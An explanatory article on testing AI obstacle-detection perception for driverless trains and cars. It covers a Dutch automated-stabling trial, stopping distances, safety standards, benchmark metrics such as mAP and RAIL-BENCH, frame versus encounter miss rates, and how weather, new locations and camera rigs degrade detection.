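# Field testing of AI perception for trains and road vehicles before deployment

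## What does an AI perception component do, and how is it tested before deployment?

The perception component of a driverless train or road vehicle consists of the sensors and software that detect nearby objects, locate them and determine whether they are in the vehicle's path. Separate software decides whether to brake. Open railways and public roads have no barriers to keep people, animals and other vehicles out of the way, so a missed object can lead to a collision. Developers therefore test the component in stages, starting with recorded images and ending on a vehicle in traffic. A field test is any test of the component installed on a real vehicle in its real surroundings, from a parked train in a yard to supervised running among other trains.

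### One obstacle, from sensor to brake

*Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI perception component in unusual detail. The Dutch operator Nederlandse Spoorwegen and the manufacturer CAF converted a passenger train to run without a driver's input between Hengelo and Enschede. Suppose a person is standing on the track ahead of the train.

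The chain begins with two cameras side by side, which deliver ten images a second. Darkness, glare or fog can hide a person from the cameras, and a person far away covers only a few pixels. The train also carried LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, but the team left it out of the tests in motion because of doubts about its reliability.

The detector, a neural network, then draws a box around each object it recognises and labels it as a person, train, buffer stop or road vehicle. Two kinds of error can arise. A false negative is a real obstacle that the component does not report, such as a person on the track who gets no box. A false positive is a reported obstacle that does not exist or is not in the vehicle's path, such as a shadow labelled as a person. On 600 images set aside for checking, the Dutch network mainly missed distant obstacles and those in crowds or groups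 of parked vehicles. The four labels are also a limit, because none of them covers an obstacle such as a fallen tree.

A tracker links the boxes from one image to the next. It uses a Kalman filter, which predicts where an object should be from its earlier motion and corrects the prediction with each new detection. The tracker can keep track of the person when the detector misses them in an image, and it can discard a box that appears in only one image. However, a tracker that waits for several detections before accepting a new object reports that object later.

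The software then turns the box into a position. The person appears at slightly different places in the two images, and the software calculates the distance Z from the shift d between them using Z = fB/d, where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the cameras. Because d shrinks as Z grows, a matching error of a fixed fraction of a pixel causes a distance error that grows roughly with Z². After corrections, Braakman and colleagues found camera errors below 10% over the first 100 m, or less than 5 m for a person 50 m away. LiDAR distances were accurate to within 1 m.

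Whether the train should stop depends on the person's position relative to the track as well as their distance from the train. A second learned model estimates the course of the rails as far as the first switch, and the software calculates the person's distance from the middle of the track. The train stops for anyone between the rails or within half a metre of the track, and slows for anyone up to 1.5 m away. An error in the estimated curve can put objects on the wrong side of these boundaries. In the Dutch trial, the software sometimes counted trains on the neighbouring track as obstacles in curves. The opposite error would place a person who is on the track safely beside it, so a correct detection would end as a false negative.

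The last step is the braking request. As a precaution, the software treats objects as nearer than measured and continues to treat an obstacle as present for a while after it disappears. The four processing units between image and brake command have maximum cycle times of 100, 100, 100 and 128 milliseconds, which add up to 428 (the trial report gives 418). Image capture, the network and the brakes themselves add further delay. Braakman and colleagues allowed one second for the total delay, which they call a rough estimate from field experience.

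### Component accuracy and system safety

That second matters because the train keeps moving. At speed v, with reaction time t and deceleration a, the stopping distance is

D = vt + v²/2a.

The Dutch train brakes at no more than 1.1 m/s². From 34 km/h, it travels 9.4 m before the brakes act and another 40 m before it stops, about 50 m in all. The camera system's detection range for a person, meaning the distance at which the component reports a given object consistently, was also 50 m. The team therefore concluded that the system could cover speeds up to about 34 km/h in good visibility.

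From 80 km/h the same train needs 247 m to stop. If the component worked as designed and reported a person at 50 m, the train would still hit that person at about 75 km/h. The 34 km/h figure assumes the train can use the full 50 m, with no gap left before the obstacle. The Dutch software is designed to stop the train at least 15 m short of an obstacle, which leaves only 35 m for stopping, and for that distance the formula gives about 28 km/h.

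A perception component's accuracy is how well its reports match what was there, but the safety of the whole system also depends on speed, brakes, delay and what the rest of the vehicle does with those reports. *RailVQA* (2026), a paper on visual reasoning for trains, criticizes much of the earlier work on railway vision for failing to connect visual features with the physical limits on a train's motion.

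The encounter is a useful unit for testing perception. It is one approach to one obstacle, from the moment the obstacle could first be seen until the vehicle stops, passes or hits it. For example, a train approaching a mannequin at 20 km/h might come within detection range at 50 m and have to start braking by about 20 m. It covers the 30 m between in 5.4 seconds, during which its cameras deliver about 54 images. The train can still stop in time if the system misses the mannequin in the first few images, but it will hit the mannequin if the system misses it in all 54, perhaps because the clothing blends into the ballast. The encounter miss rate is the share of encounters in which the system reports the obstacle too late for the vehicle to stop. A score computed image by image does not measure this rate directly.

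*safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025), a talk on a German research project for driverless regional trains, describes a similar measure. Regional trains rarely meet obstacles, so the project judged safety by the probability that perception fails when an obstacle is present.

### Trains, cars and sealed metros

There has been far more research on obstacle detection for road vehicles than for trains, but the results do not apply directly to trains. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023), a study of driverless freight trains, gives two reasons: the detection distances differ, and a train's system must identify which track an obstacle is on.

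A train cannot steer around an obstacle, so it can only brake. A car that brakes at 7 m/s², a usual value on a dry road, stops from 80 km/h in about 58 m with the same one-second delay, less than a quarter of the Dutch train's distance, and it may also be able to swerve. However, the rails fix the train's path in advance, once the position of the switches is known, whereas a car's path depends on its steering. A car also meets pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles throughout a journey, many of them moving unpredictably, so it has more chances to fail per hour and its developers have more encounters to learn from.

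Driverless metros have run for decades with little need to detect obstacles, because platform screen doors and secured tracks keep people out. Gleirscher and colleagues consider unexpected obstacles negligible in such closed systems. Regional lines have no comparable protection. Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues (2026), in *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation*, point to mixed freight and passenger traffic, tracks without physical barriers and frequent unprotected level crossings.

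Railways describe the division of work between staff and machinery by grades of automation, abbreviated GoA. The British regulator's guidance, the Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), reproduces the standard list of who is responsible for each task. For obstacles it comes to this:

| Grade | Name | Who prevents collisions with obstacles and people |
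| --- | --- | --- |
| GoA0 | On-sight operation | Staff |
| GoA1 | Non-automated operation | Staff |
| GoA2 | Semi-automated operation | Staff: a driver supervises automatic driving |
| GoA3 | Driverless operation | Technical system; an attendant is on board |
| GoA4 | Unattended operation | Technical system; no staff needed on board |

Responsibility for watching the track passes from a person to a machine between GoA2 and GoA3. Under the British guidance, detection should also reach further ahead as a train's speed rises, so far as is reasonably practicable. Main-line railways already have a common European specification for GoA2, but driverless passenger running on open track is at an earlier stage. The Czech railcar EDITA was demonstrated in September 2025, and Europe's Rail, the European Union's railway research partnership, describes it as Europe's first autonomous passenger train demonstrated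 in an open environment.

Whatever the grade, developers must define the automation's operational design domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather, light and traffic it is designed for. A narrow domain might be "daylight, dry weather, up to 20 km/h, on the shunting tracks at Enschede", which roughly fits the Dutch tests with a mannequin. Wild, Becker and colleagues observe in *Towards Virtual Testing of Perception in the Railway Domain* that engineers can model the surroundings of a closed metro comprehensively but cannot fully cover those of an open line. A train on an open line must therefore detect when it has left its design domain, and then stop or hand over control.

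### A detector without a full specification

Engineers writing conventional signalling software can list which routes conflict and check the program against that list. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for what a person looks like when standing, crouching, carrying an umbrella or half hidden by a pillar, so developers collect labelled images, 8,835 of them for the Dutch network, and adjust the network's parameters until its output matches the labels.

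ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, is based on the assumption that developers specify a component's safety requirements completely and verify each refinement against them. Perception tasks are difficult to specify this way. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) raises the question "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" and argues that a training set is not an adequate substitute, because a specification applies to a potentially infinite set of cases. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), tests cannot fully verify perception without a full specification, so they are generally incomplete.

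Part of the conventional method still applies. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argues that developers can still state high-level requirements completely and check their collected data against a specification, but that the standard should relax its requirement that perception functions be completely specified. For trains, Gleirscher and colleagues would use the new methods only for obstacle detection. Engineers can specify and certify the train's reaction to a reported obstacle in the ordinary way.

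Writing a more precise requirement helps only to a degree. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of detecting a pedestrian within 50 m, with a lengthwise error of at most 1 m. This requirement is clear, but no current perception system can meet it with certainty. A system may also miss the pedestrian without any broken part or programming mistake, whereas ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions and assumes that the intended behaviour is safe. ISO's AI safety specification *Road vehicles* (2024) now covers risks from insufficient outputs of AI elements.

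Railways have less guidance. *Railway Applications* (2023), from the European electrotechnical standards body CENELEC, replaced the older standard for railway software. A draft amendment, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), addresses machine learning and went out for enquiry in April 2026. However, its guidance covers only areas that are not safety-critical, according to a summary by the Estonian standards body EVS (2026). The lack of guidance for safety-critical uses makes testing more important.

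### From labelled images to service

The first tests use recordings in which people have marked the objects. These marks serve as ground truth, an independent record of what was there. A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled recordings with a scoring rule. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026), for example, includes tasks for finding rails, objects and vegetation. Developers can rerun a benchmark after every change and compare detectors on equal terms. However, it does not test braking, and it covers only situations that someone has filmed.

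Simulation can supply the missing events. Wild and colleagues propose recording a line from an ordinary train, rebuilding its tracks and surroundings from the recording, and then adding dangers such as a road user blocking a level crossing. This puts nobody at risk, and the simulator provides the exact position of every object. The main weakness is that the simulation may not closely resemble the real line. Wild and colleagues cite experiments by Talwar and others in which detection got significantly worse when training and test scenes differed in features such as lane width. These differences affected detection more than visual realism did.

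The next tests use real equipment. For the Czech project, Gurnik and colleagues describe testing single modules or small groups of modules on a bench, then installing them on the railcar to check the connections, and then running scenarios on the line. Static tests, done with the vehicle parked, add the real sensors in their final positions under natural light. The Dutch team used a yard at Amersfoort to measure how far away the system could detect a mannequin and to check that the train would not start with a person in front of it.

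Driving towards a dummy on a closed track adds motion, vibration, delay and the brakes to the test, so the team can observe an entire encounter. The Dutch trial did this at 20 km/h on dedicated tracks inside a working yard. Because staff choose the obstacle, these tests involve fewer surprises. The Dutch mannequin, for example, was adult-sized and wore a reflective vest because the team expected to encounter people like that during shunting.

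Supervised running in traffic exposes the component to events that no tester arranged, such as passengers standing close to a platform edge. A qualified safety driver stays on board and can take over. A more cautious form is shadow mode, in which a human drives throughout and the component runs without controlling the vehicle. In either form, a train may run for many hours without meeting a real obstacle on its track.

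These stages seldom run strictly in order. The Dutch team, for example, trained its detector on images gathered in successive rounds during the static and moving tests. The process also continues after the system enters service. Zeller argues that learned perception needs stricter monitoring in operation than conventional systems, partly because conditions may come to differ from those in the data, a problem known as distribution shift. An example would be the first snowfall on a line that developers had filmed only in summer.

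## What does a benchmark score measure, and what does it leave out?

A benchmark score for object detection measures how closely a detector's boxes match the boxes people drew on the same recordings. Most benchmarks combine intersection over union, precision and recall into a single figure called mean average precision.

### From boxes to a score

A detector almost never draws exactly the same box as a human annotator, so a benchmark needs a rule for what counts as a match. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a person fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 8 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,200 pixels and together cover 4,800, so the IoU is 0.67. The detection is correct if the benchmark requires an IoU of 0.5, but if it requires 0.7, the same box is a false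 positive and the person counts as missed.

The detector also gives each box a confidence value, and the developer sets the minimum value for a box to count as a report. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Suppose a set of images shows five people and the detector draws six boxes. Each row below gives the precision and recall if the developer accepts that box and all the boxes above it.

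| Confidence | Correct? | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | Yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.80 | No | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.70 | Yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.50 | No | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.40 | Yes | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Recall rises by 0.2 with each correct box, so here

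AP = 0.2 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0) = 0.68.

The zero stands for the fifth person, whom the detector never finds. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of the AP values for all classes. If the same detector had an AP of 0.90 for trains, its mAP over the two classes would be 0.79.

AP summarises a detector's performance across all confidence thresholds, but a train runs with only one. The detector with an AP of 0.68 finds 60% of people if the developer accepts only boxes with confidence above 0.6, and 80% if the developer accepts every box, so the AP is not the share of people it finds. The confidence values are also not reliable probabilities, because neural networks tend to be overconfident, as Wild and colleagues point out.

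### RAIL-BENCH and a road benchmark

The *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*, published in April 2026, comes from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research. Its developers call it the first perception benchmark suite for railways. It has five tasks:

| Task | Data | Score | Best baseline result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect objects | 2,500 images | mAP, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 | 39.6% (easy), 30.4% (moderate), 20.8% (hard) |
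| Find the rails | The same 2,500 images | Average of two line-matching scores | 45.6% |
| Mark vegetation | 740 images | Mean IoU, calculated by pixel | 77.3% |
| Track people | 4 sequences of 18 to 25 seconds | HOTA, which combines detection with keeping each person's identity | None reported |
| Estimate the camera's motion | 50 daylight sequences covering 11.7 km | Error in the estimated path | None reported |

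The object classes are people, bicycles, road vehicles, trains, signals, signal poles and catenary poles, which carry the overhead wires. The images come from two earlier railway datasets, unpublished recordings by the same teams and YouTube videos. The developers picked the images by hand, favouring complex scenes such as stations, switches and level crossings. They took the training and test images from different places so that a detector cannot do well just by recognising a familiar stretch of line. The test labels are secret, and users upload their detector's output for automatic scoring.

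DINO-DETR, the best object detector tested, was first trained on general photographs. Further training on railway images raised its average precision for people from 54.5% to 71.2% at an intersection-over-union threshold of 0.5, but its average precision for bicycles was still only 15.3%.

For rails, the team designed a new score, LineAP, which divides each line into short segments and gives credit for each one the detector gets right. A segment matches if it lies close enough to the true rail and differs from it by less than 10° in direction. The permitted distance depends on the track's apparent width at that point in the image. At one setting it is a tenth of the track width, or about 16 cm on the ground.

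*nuScenes* (2019) remains a common benchmark for road vehicles, and *GraphBEV++* (2026) is one recent paper that uses it. *nuScenes* has 1,000 driving scenes, labeled twice a second. A detector must place each object in three dimensions and estimate its velocity, using up to half a second of sensor data. The railway object task uses single camera images and two-dimensional boxes, so a detector could get a perfect score without measuring the distance to any object.

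*nuScenes* also matches predicted objects to true ones by the distance between their centres on the ground instead of by IoU, because a small position error can reduce a pedestrian's IoU to zero. Its overall score, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), is based half on mAP and half on errors in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes.

### Distance, danger and missing labels

RAIL-BENCH defines difficulty by an object's size in the image and how much of it is hidden. The easy level covers objects of at least 2,500 pixels that are less than a quarter hidden. The moderate level also allows objects as small as 900 pixels and up to three quarters hidden, and the hard level includes everything. But the images range from about 2 to 20 megapixels. For the same field of view, a person who covers a given number of pixels would be about three times as far away in the largest images as in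 the smallest. The difficulty levels therefore do not correspond to detection ranges, and nobody can tell from the score whether a detector finds people 50 m away.

The score also gives little information about how soon a detector finds an object. *CaTDet* (2018) defines delay as the number of frames between an object's appearance and its first detection, because the first detection determines when the vehicle can respond. *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* (Mao, Yang and Dally, 2019) tested a wide range of video detectors and found that most kept their AP while their delay increased drastically. At 34 km/h, the Dutch train described earlier travels almost a metre between images, so it covers more than 9 m of its 50 m detection range during a ten-frame delay.

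A benchmark score can also leave out computing time. The *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) notes that some tests compare a component's reports with the scene as it was when the sensor recorded the data. This simplifies matching but removes the effect of slow processing from the score.

Standard scores also give equal weight to harmless and dangerous misses. Missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane lowers recall by as much as missing a vehicle 10 m ahead on a collision course, as Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*.

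Averaging over classes has a similar effect, because mAP gives catenary poles the same weight as people. When the RAIL-BENCH team trained another detector, YOLO11L, on railway images, its mAP over the seven classes rose from about 18% to 32% at an IoU threshold of 0.5. About three quarters of that gain came from signals and poles. AP for people rose from 45.4% to 58.7%, and AP for bicycles fell from 6.9% to 4.4%.

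A benchmark score does not measure whether a detector finds objects outside the class list. A detector that misses a fallen tree, a cow or a boulder loses no points in RAIL-BENCH, though one that reports the tree as a person gets a false positive. *nuScenes* has labels for 23 classes, but its detection task scores only ten.

Label errors can raise or lower a score. In the example with five people, if the annotator overlooked the person whom the detector found with a confidence of 0.95, that correct box would count as a false positive and AP would drop from 0.68 to 0.38. If the annotator instead overlooked the one person whom the detector also missed, AP would rise from 0.68 to 0.85, although the detector would be no better. Label errors are therefore especially misleading when the detector makes the same errors, which is most likely where people are hard to see.

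Such errors are common enough to matter. The RAIL-BENCH developers found incomplete labels in all 135 scenes of an earlier dataset of pedestrians near railways. In *GateTrace* (2026), a study of how well software tracks people in crowd videos, two annotators checked 88 of the reference events, each of which recorded a person crossing. Both annotators initially confirmed 64 of the 88 events, but only 18 of the 34 in which the person was hard to see.

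### Frames and encounters

Most detection scores count objects frame by frame, not by encounter. Suppose a test contains 100 encounters of 100 frames each, and the detector finds the obstacle in 9,500 of the 10,000 frames. Its frame recall is 95%, which is compatible with very different results:

| Pattern of misses | Frame recall | Encounter miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The detector misses every obstacle in 5 scattered frames | 95% | Near 0% |
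| The detector misses 5 obstacles in every frame and always finds the other 95 | 95% | 5% |

The tracker can fill in scattered misses, but when misses are persistent it never receives a detection, and the train hits one obstacle in twenty.

A detector that misses an object in one frame is more likely to miss it in the next, because the causes of a miss usually last. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that the chance of detection depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings, such as a black car that absorbs laser pulses. The mannequin in the earlier example was in view for 54 frames before the train had to brake. If the detector had a 5% chance of missing it in each frame, independently of the others, the chance of missing it in all 54 would be 0.05⁵⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁷¹, which is far lower than any real detector could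 achieve.

A simple model combines the two patterns. Let a share q of obstacles be undetectable, and let the detector miss the others with probability p in each of n frames, independently. Then

encounter miss rate = q + (1 − q)pⁿ.

With q = 1% and p = 4%, frame recall is again about 95%. Over 54 frames the second term is practically zero, so the encounter miss rate is 1%. A faster camera would add frames without reducing that rate.

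Real recordings contain both patterns. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies objects that a detector finds in every frame but one. Kaul and colleagues describe a vehicle in the test car's own lane that a detector using cameras and LiDAR missed for about 16 seconds. They counted an object as missed if the detector predicted no centre within 2 m of it, so the detector may have reported the vehicle in the wrong place.

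A detector with 95% frame recall can fail in more than 5% of encounters if it detects obstacles late. If a human driver stops short of each obstacle and waits while the cameras keep recording, the detector could miss the obstacle in all 54 frames before the last safe braking point and then detect it in all of the next 1,026. Its frame recall would be 95%, even though it detected every obstacle too late to brake safely.

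The tracker with the best frame score may still have the best event score. *GateTrace* compared trackers by frame metrics and by the share of crossings they recorded, and the two methods gave opposite rankings in only 3 of 56 comparisons. However, a ranking does not show how many events the best tracker misses, or which ones. Among the crossings that both annotators initially confirmed, a tracker called ByteTrack missed 8 of 18 when the person was hard to see and none of 18 when the person was clearly visible.

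### Weighting errors by danger

Several researchers have proposed scores that give more weight to dangerous errors. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) introduced safety-weighted recall, in which each object counts according to its importance for safety. The weight combines the object's distance, whether its path crosses the vehicle's, and the time left before a collision (*Object criticality for safer navigation*, 2024). Suppose one person on the track has a weight of 0.9 and four people on a platform have 0.1 each. A detector that misses only the person on the track has an ordinary recall of 80%, but its weighted recall is 0.4/1.3, or 31%.

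One position error can also be more dangerous than another, even when both boxes have the same IoU. A box placed 2 m too close makes the vehicle brake early, while one placed 2 m too far away may make it brake late. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, therefore require a predicted box to cover the whole object as seen from the vehicle and to be no farther away than the object. A detector could meet this rule by placing every box directly in front of the vehicle, which would then never move, so the paper uses the rule alongside accuracy scores. A later version, NDS-USC, is the average of NDS and a score for how well the boxes meet the rule.

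Kaul and colleagues instead calculate how hard the vehicle would have to brake because of an error. For a stationary object that the detector misses until it is at distance R, the required deceleration at speed v with reaction time t is

a = v² / 2(R − vt).

A vehicle travelling at 36 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and an object 30 m away, must brake at about 1.9 m/s² to stop in time. Kaul and colleagues class any value below 2 m/s² as safe. That is reasonable for a car, but the Dutch train cannot brake harder than 1.1 m/s², so a railway would need its own thresholds.

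One study measures false positives by the total speed a vehicle would lose by braking for objects that do not exist. On *nuScenes*, one detector produced 40,172 false cars and another 36,239, but the second caused about 50% more lost speed because its false cars lasted longer. By the study's measures, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds for a critical error.

A serious weakness of the method is that its collision check has no information about lane positions, and about 90% of the missed cars it classed as critical were outside the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend the method for finding errors worth examining, but not for safety certification.

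Other proposals combine several factors into one number. *EPSM* (2025) gives a joint score for objects and lanes, and *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) sorts its score into five grades from insufficient to excellent. According to both papers, neither score guarantees a safe vehicle. A single number also does not show which errors produced it. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) instead calculates a separate miss rate for each category of error, which is more useful to an engineer who has to fix the errors.

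### Do better scores mean better driving?

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, compared the scores of 16 LiDAR detectors with the number of collisions each had in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained eight detector designs and saved each one halfway through training and at the end. They then ran each saved detector on 36 routes of about 1.5 km, with the rest of the driving software unchanged. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, report a similar comparison from their own simulations. The table gives the strength of the correlation with collisions, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

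| Score | Schreier and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AP or mAP | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| AP weighted towards near objects | 0.955 | Not tested |
| NDS-USC | Not tested | 0.925 |

Ordinary scores clearly correlate with collisions, and scores that account for danger correlate more strongly. But the evidence is limited. Schreier and colleagues calculated the scores on data recorded during the same simulated drives, so their detectors faced no new conditions between the benchmark and the road. They also used only one planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path. The figure for NDS-USC comes from the team that invented it. Above all, a correlation helps rank detectors but does not show how often the best one will miss an obstacle.

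A model can drive more safely even when its accuracy drops slightly. Liao and colleagues trained the driving model SparseDrive to give more weight to the near side of each object. Its detection score (NDS) fell from 52.4% to 51.5%, but the collision rate of its planned paths on *nuScenes* also fell, from 0.111% to 0.078%.

*Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) compared four main types of lane detector in simulated lane keeping. Higher benchmark scores went with worse driving, with correlations of −0.55 or stronger. One likely reason is that the benchmark weights all visible lane lines equally, although a car depends mainly on the lines of its own lane and on the parts closest to it.

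Studies of complete driving models have also had mixed results. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with the same error on recorded data could drive very differently, although better test data and metrics improved the match between test results and driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight planners on recorded data and in simulation. The overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.90, but the collision score on recorded data had a correlation of only 0.45 with simulated driving. According to *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025), it is still unclear whether tests on recorded data reflect performance on the road.

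Simulated driving also lets researchers count dangerous events directly. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) counts how often a vehicle failed to brake when it had to and how often it braked hard unnecessarily. The count of missed braking is close to an encounter miss rate and provides more data than collisions do. In 465 simulated drives per system, the proposed method had two preventable collisions and ordinary full-resolution detection had six, too few to show which is safer.

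### Comparing and rejecting detectors

Benchmarks are most useful for choosing between detectors, because they test every detector under the same conditions, whereas light, weather and traffic change between field tests. Rerunning a benchmark after a software change can also show whether better detection of people has made detection of bicycles worse. Secret test labels, as in RAIL-BENCH, make it harder to tune a detector to the test set.

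Benchmarks are also faster than other tests. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to calculate the scores for a detector and three days to test it in the simulator. A field test would take even longer and could put people at risk. A detector that often misses large, unobstructed people in good images is not ready for a train, and a benchmark can show this before a field test.

A good benchmark score shows that a detector is worth testing further, but it does not give the encounter miss rate, even if conditions in service match those in the benchmark. Railways also have no agreed way yet to score the whole perception component. Wild and colleagues note that measures such as IoU need adapting before engineers can use them to compare a train's uncertain picture of its surroundings with the ground truth, and they regard suitable test criteria as an open research question.

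## Why does detection performance change between the laboratory and the field?

Distribution shift can raise a detector's miss rate in service even if nobody changes its software. Difficult conditions, such as rain at night, may be more common in service than in the test data. The vehicle's cameras, mountings and computer may also differ from those used in the tests, so the detector may miss more obstacles in the same weather and light.

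### The miss rate as a weighted sum

Suppose engineers sort all encounters into conditions, with each encounter in exactly one. Let w_c be the share of encounters in condition c and m_c the encounter miss rate in that condition. The overall miss rate is then

M = Σ w_c m_c.

Take a detector that misses 1% of obstacles on clear days and 20% in rain at night.

| | Clear day | Rain at night | Overall miss rate |
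| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | 95% of encounters | 5% of encounters | 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95% |
| Service | 70% of encounters | 30% of encounters | 0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 20% = 6.7% |

The detector is unchanged, but its miss rate is more than three times as high in service. An operator who knows how often each condition occurs in service can correct for this by using those frequencies in the formula.

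Reweighting the benchmark results works only if the miss rate within each condition is the same in service as in the benchmark. If dirt on the lens raised the clear-day miss rate from 1% to 3%, the overall rate in service would be 8.1%, and the reweighted results would not show the increase.

A benchmark gives no estimate of performance in conditions it does not include. Suppose 10% of encounters in service happen in snow, and the detector misses 6.7% of obstacles in the rest. If the benchmark has no recordings in snow, the miss rate there could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate could be anything from 6% to 16%, however many summer recordings are added.

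The result also depends on how finely engineers divide the conditions. "Rain at night" includes both drizzle in a lit station and a storm on an unlit line, so a 20% miss rate measured mostly in stations may greatly underestimate the rate on the open line. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues note in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) that the necessary level of detail is still a research question, and that a cautious approach would need an impractically large number of test samples.

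### Weather, light and distance

In the dark, a camera collects less light, so its images are noisier, or blurred if it uses a longer exposure. Fog reduces contrast, especially for distant objects. Fog and rain also scatter laser pulses, which weakens the LiDAR signal from real objects and can produce false points in the air. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Yan and Bengtsson, 2026) reviews the weather-related weaknesses of each type of sensor used at level crossings.

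In *SynRailObs*, Guo and Rambach (2025) measured how some of these conditions affect railway obstacle detection. They trained detectors on synthetic images, made by pasting people, rocks, animals and vehicles onto frames from videos of railway lines. They tested the detectors on real images from an 80 m track site in Chengdu, where machines produced rain and smog. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

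| Condition | RE-DETR | Faster R-CNN | NanoDet | YOLOv5-s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 63.7% | 59.1% | 59.2% | 58.7% |
| Rain | 53.9% | 49.7% | 51.1% | 52.4% |
| Fog | 46.8% | 40.9% | 36.1% | 38.9% |
| Dark | 34.1% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 31.8% |

RE-DETR had the highest score in every condition, but it lost almost half its mAP in the dark. Guo and Rambach suggest that their training images included too few scenes in fog and darkness. If so, adding more of these scenes might recover part of the loss, though it would not restore detail that the camera never recorded.

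RE-DETR's mAP also fell with distance, from 74.2% for obstacles within 15 m to 48.1% for those 60 to 75 m away. At 70 m, an obstacle was smaller than 20 pixels. The site was too short to test detection at the distances a faster train needs to stop, such as the 247 m the Dutch train needs from 80 km/h.

Engineers cannot put these scores into the weighted sum because they are not miss rates. Guo and Rambach also classified 15-second clips by a majority vote over 150 frames, and all the detectors were more than 92% accurate. But the Dutch train travels about 142 m in 15 seconds at 34 km/h, so a correct vote at the end of a clip could come far too late.

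Artificial weather adds another uncertainty. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that testers should compare artificial rain with real rain and check that both reduce detection performance in the same way, rather than rely on the rainfall intensity set on a machine.

### New places and unfamiliar objects

A detector learns what obstacles look like against particular backgrounds, and a new line may have different ballast, platforms, vegetation or signals. Public railway data cover only a small part of this variety. RailSem19 has 8,500 images from trains and trams, all taken from YouTube videos. OSDaR23 has data from several types of sensor, but few of its sequences show a moving train for more than ten frames, according to *OSDaR-AR* (2026). At the Dutch train's ten images a second, ten frames last one second, which is too short for most encounters. ESRORAD contains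 only a few railway scenes because it was recorded from a car, as *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* notes.

Unfamiliar objects are hard to detect even in good weather. Guo and Rambach added random shapes with random textures to their training images to teach the detectors to report objects outside the named classes. RE-DETR then scored 68.6% for parcels and 65.8% for steel boards, neither of which was in the training data, but only 48.4% for branches. The random textures probably contributed little, because adding them alone raised overall mAP by 0.4 percentage points.

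The detectors sometimes reported parcels and cubes as rocks, which would not matter if the train braked for all three, but they often missed branches altogether. Storms both bring down branches and reduce visibility, so results for branches in good light and for people in rain do not show how often a detector will miss a branch in a storm.

### Different cameras and mountings

Developers often want to use one detector on several types of vehicle. Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, using 14 camera arrangements, or rigs, on simulated road vehicles ranging from a sports car to a fire engine. They replayed the same scenes for each rig, so that only the cameras' number, positions, directions and fields of view changed. They trained each of four detectors on one rig at a time and tested it on the others.

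Three of the four detectors failed almost completely when the cameras' field of view differed from the one used in training. One rig, for example, had 90° cameras instead of the basic rig's 65° cameras. In images 1,280 pixels wide, which both rigs produced, a person 1.7 m tall and 20 m away would be about 85 pixels tall at 65° but only 54 at 90°. A detector that had learned to judge distance from size in the 65° images would therefore place the person about 31 m away.

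Training a detector on several sensor rigs did not prevent a drop in performance on new ones. Bader and colleagues trained one detector, BEVFusion, on a mixture of six rigs, using the same total amount of data as for one rig. On three rigs outside the mixture, its mAP was 38%, 71% and 48% lower than when they trained it on the rig used for testing.

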